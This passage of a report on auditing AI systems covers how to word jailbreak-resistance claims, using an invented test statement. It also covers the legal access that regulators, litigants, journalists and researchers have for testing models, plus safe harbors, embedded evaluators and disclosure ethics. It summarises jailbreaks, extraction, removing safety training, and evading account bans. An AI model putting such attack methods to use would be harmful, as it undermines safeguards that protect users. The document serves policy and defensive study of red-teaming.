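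The company should keep records that let others check the claim. Goel and colleagues list what auditors need, including the benchmark version, the grader's settings, and a log of every prompt and response with the time and model version. They also call for retesting whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears.

Take an invented company that advertises: "Independent tests prove that our assistant cannot be jailbroken." With invented figures, a defensible version might read:

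> In November 2026, an outside firm tested version 3.2 of our assistant, with the filters and tools that customers get. We paid the firm, and its testers used an ordinary customer account. They drew 1,000 requests for help with fraud at random from a private collection and altered each with a randomly chosen public jailbreak. The grader found no harmful answers. A manual check indicates that the grader catches at least 85% of harmful answers, so at 95% confidence the success rate for attacks of this kind is below about 0.35%. Two specialists then spent 80 hours designing new attacks against our defenses, and none worked. The firm tested only this version and only single messages in English. This result expires on February 28, 2027, or earlier if we change the assistant or learn of a jailbreak that works on it.

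The two tests in this statement support different claims. The 0.35% limit comes from random sampling, so it applies only to the public jailbreaks and the type of request that the firm sampled. The 80-hour search gives some evidence about attackers who adapt, at least those with similar skill and time, but it doesn't produce a percentage. A bank that serves customers in French, or expects attackers to spend months on the system, would know from the statement that it needs another test.

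## Are auditors and journalists allowed to attack a system?

Permission depends mostly on who is testing. A regulator can order a company to open its systems, and a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to order it. A journalist or independent researcher usually has only the access an ordinary customer has, under terms the company sets. These outsiders also need attacks most, because they can't inspect the system directly. For example, they may need membership inference to infer whether a novel was in the training data, while a regulator with access to the data can search for it.

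### Regulators

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority audit how a company handles personal data, inspect its premises and equipment, and order it to provide information. An authority that doubts a company's tests of whether a model is anonymous can therefore investigate for itself.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to tell whether the company complies with the law. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate large-scale risks. The office can demand access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test it.

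The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. A company may have to provide the model's parameters, the infrastructure the model runs on, and any access its own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity. Without a record of the test questions, the company can't easily train on them or work out which answers the evaluators expect. It might still recognize the evaluators' queries as they arrive, but evaluators who have the parameters can avoid this by running the model themselves.

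The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The detailed rules followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI.

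The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Those requests ask companies questions but don't involve testing their models. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

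When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who work under contract with the companies, but it doesn't automatically disqualify them. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so the public may not learn everything they find. Article 92 covers only general-purpose models, so it wouldn't help anyone investigate a lender's credit scores.

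### Litigants

A court can order a company to disclose records that no attack could recover, such as the millions of ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had to hand over to the New York Times and other plaintiffs. But a plaintiff needs a plausible claim before a court will order disclosure, and she may be able to base that claim on an extracted passage or a membership test.

Both sides in a lawsuit can be asked to disclose evidence. OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the Times's examples, and any auditor whose findings end up in court is likely to face a similar request. Courts often let companies keep the material they disclose confidential, so a journalist covering the case may never see it.

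### Everyone else

Other auditors have to accept the service's terms. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have banned customers from reverse engineering its models, extracting output automatically and bypassing safety measures. Read literally, those bans cover model extraction, data extraction and jailbreaks. Even posing as a 13-year-old, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, may break a service's rules requiring accurate account information.

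A company could sue over a breach of its terms, but it is more likely to close the user's account. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported evidence that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against people who try to infringe copyright. Southen opened two more accounts to finish his project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

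*MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment and ran only a smaller test on it, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. The study reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Its main results therefore cover only companies that tolerated the testing.

Account bans also affect which models researchers test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that independent research concentrated on Meta's open models, because nobody can lose an account for testing a model on their own computer. As a result, outsiders may know most about the models that are easiest to test, even if more people use others.

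### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Researchers in the United States also worried about section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and their allies requested an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, including tests for bias and harmful output.

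The Justice Department called for legal protection for AI research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Opponents, including groups that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, said the proposed exemption was so broad that it could cover disc players.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request, mainly because she concluded that section 1201 wasn't what was stopping the researchers. Even with an exemption, a company could still close their accounts. She also concluded that most of what they described isn't circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, adopted her recommendations in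 full.

| What a researcher might do | Does section 1201 prohibit it? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban | No | The researcher logs in with valid credentials |
| Avoid or work around limits on the number of queries | Probably not | The limits don't require a user to supply anything to gain access |
| Use jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system processes them like any other prompt |
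| Remove a model's safety training by training it further | Probably not | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control |
| Break into the login system | Possibly | Passwords do control access |

The Register also found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone, since the supporters gave no concrete example of research abandoned because of it. An Office official said the refusal was not a statement about the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

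The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit can now cite it. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had some reason to present the result favorably, since he had spoken at the Office's hearings on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, which asked for that clarification. But a court could disagree with the Register, and her conclusions cover only the techniques described to her. An auditor who broke the encryption on a device to test its AI software for bias might still violate the law.

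In the next round, now under way, the Register of Copyrights intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). There is no AI research exemption to renew, so supporters would need to win a new one. The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes and set comment deadlines between December 7, 2026 and March 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

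### Hacking laws and trade secrets

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court held that they wouldn't commit a crime under the act just by breaking the sites' terms of service.

Continuing to access a system after a company has explicitly withdrawn permission is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore violate the act even if it doesn't violate section 1201.

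The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne (2025), which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, points out that the policy doesn't explicitly cover tests for other kinds of harm. Showing that a chatbot leaks other users' passwords probably counts as security research, but it is less clear whether testing it for racial bias does. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

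Trade secret law is another risk, especially for model extraction. US law generally allows reverse engineering, but a company might argue that breaking its terms, or copying on a very large scale, makes the method improper. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that a competitor's use of a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone was free to request a quote. An auditor who sends a lender's model a few hundred made-up applicants and publishes the approval rates is in a much stronger position, but she would take a greater risk by publishing a working copy of the model. EU law is more favorable in one respect, because it protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct in the public interest.

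### Proposals to protect testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows rules on reporting flaws and protecting privacy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for such research. To make this workable, Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organizations, such as universities, could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair way to appeal a suspension. They argue that researchers need both commitments because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who has lost access.

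The Register found nothing to support the paper's claims that suspensions cost researchers hundreds of dollars and that opening new accounts was "not trivial", or to show how the cost compared with a normal research budget.

A more serious objection from companies is that criminals would also claim to be researchers, and the two may send identical prompts. This problem is manageable for a legal safe harbor, because a court can later check whether the person reported the flaw and protected any data they found. It is much harder for a technical safe harbor, because the company has to decide whether to close an account during the attack.

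Vetting researchers in advance would help, but the company would also know who is testing its system. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could give those researchers' accounts better answers than it gives the public. Vetting therefore suits searches for jailbreaks better than investigations of the company's own conduct, because those investigations require accounts that look like everyone else's.

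Testing can also harm people outside the dispute. If a researcher extracts private addresses from a chatbot, the people who live there haven't agreed to the test, and the company may have to treat the extraction as a data breach. A company can reasonably refuse to protect a tester who collects thousands of addresses when a handful would show the flaw.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a broader plan, modeled on how the software industry handles security flaws. Testers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaws and protect the people who send them. A shared center would pass each report to every company affected, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

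The plan would require companies to sort through many reports. A single bad answer may be a fluke, so a useful report would need to include how often the flaw occurs and how many times the tester tried. Sharing reports is also risky, because a jailbreak known to ten companies is more likely to leak before all of them have fixed it.

Company programs have been narrower than this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy found that companies' disclosure policies generally excluded flaws unrelated to security. Some companies have since paid for jailbreaks, but with strict conditions. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks that got GPT-5 to answer dangerous biology questions was open only to approved applicants, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in 2026, but it protects testers only if the company that controls the system adopts it.

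A bounty program helps a company find weaknesses that it wants to fix. It offers little to a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book, because her findings would be evidence against the company.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Some outsiders now get far more access than any customer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

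OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can investigate questions that no outsider could answer by querying a chatbot. They also publish criticism, as when METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

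But a redaction can remove evidence that readers need to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redaction leaves readers relying on METR's judgment.

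Delays can distort the overall picture even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that 10 of 20 evaluations find a serious problem, and that companies delay five of those 10 reports. Readers would see 15 reports, of which only a third describe a problem. A report held back for a few months may also arrive too late to be useful, because the company might have already replaced the model. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026.

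The companies also choose these evaluators and agree with them on what to examine. A company is more likely to agree to an evaluation of a model's effect on dangerous research than to a search for pirated books. Evaluators who hope to keep their access have a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict, though METR's criticism suggests that this pressure isn't overwhelming.

The AI Office plans a workshop on these arrangements in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what rights to publish embedded evaluators should have, on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report, and whether reports should say if a redaction affects the conclusions. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring a break before they move between roles. Requiring evaluators to describe what they left out would be an easy improvement, since readers would at least know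 which conclusions they can't check.

### What an auditor owes other people

An auditor who has permission to test a system may still face limits on what she can do with the results. If she extracts someone's phone number in the EU, the GDPR may apply to her as well as to the company, though national laws make some exceptions for journalism. She can limit the harm by searching for the details of people who have agreed to the test, and by stopping once she has enough to prove the leak. She may have to keep some of the data as evidence, but she can encrypt it, restrict who sees it and delete it when any dispute is over.

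Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, so that the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. Without a deadline, such as the 90 days that Ahmed and colleagues allowed in their work on extracting books, a company could delay publication indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

This custom doesn't suit every audit. If a journalist tells a lender that its model rejects qualified Black applicants, the lender could change the model and deny that it did so. During a 90-day wait, the lender might also reject more such applicants. The journalist should first save dated copies of the model's answers, preferably with an independent witness, and then give the company a shorter time to respond. Notifying the developer also achieves less when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

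How much detail to publish depends on what readers need to judge the finding. In a copyright dispute, they need to see the model's output next to the original. If a chatbot revealed a stranger's address, readers can judge that finding without seeing the address. For a jailbreak, they need the success rate, the system version and the grader's error rate, but usually not the working prompt or the dangerous answer.

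In the studies cited to the U.S. Copyright Office, some researchers shortened or redacted harmful answers, and others published only a few examples or none. Withholding too much makes a study impossible to check, so an auditor who leaves out the prompts should give the full records to another laboratory or a regulator that can repeat the test.
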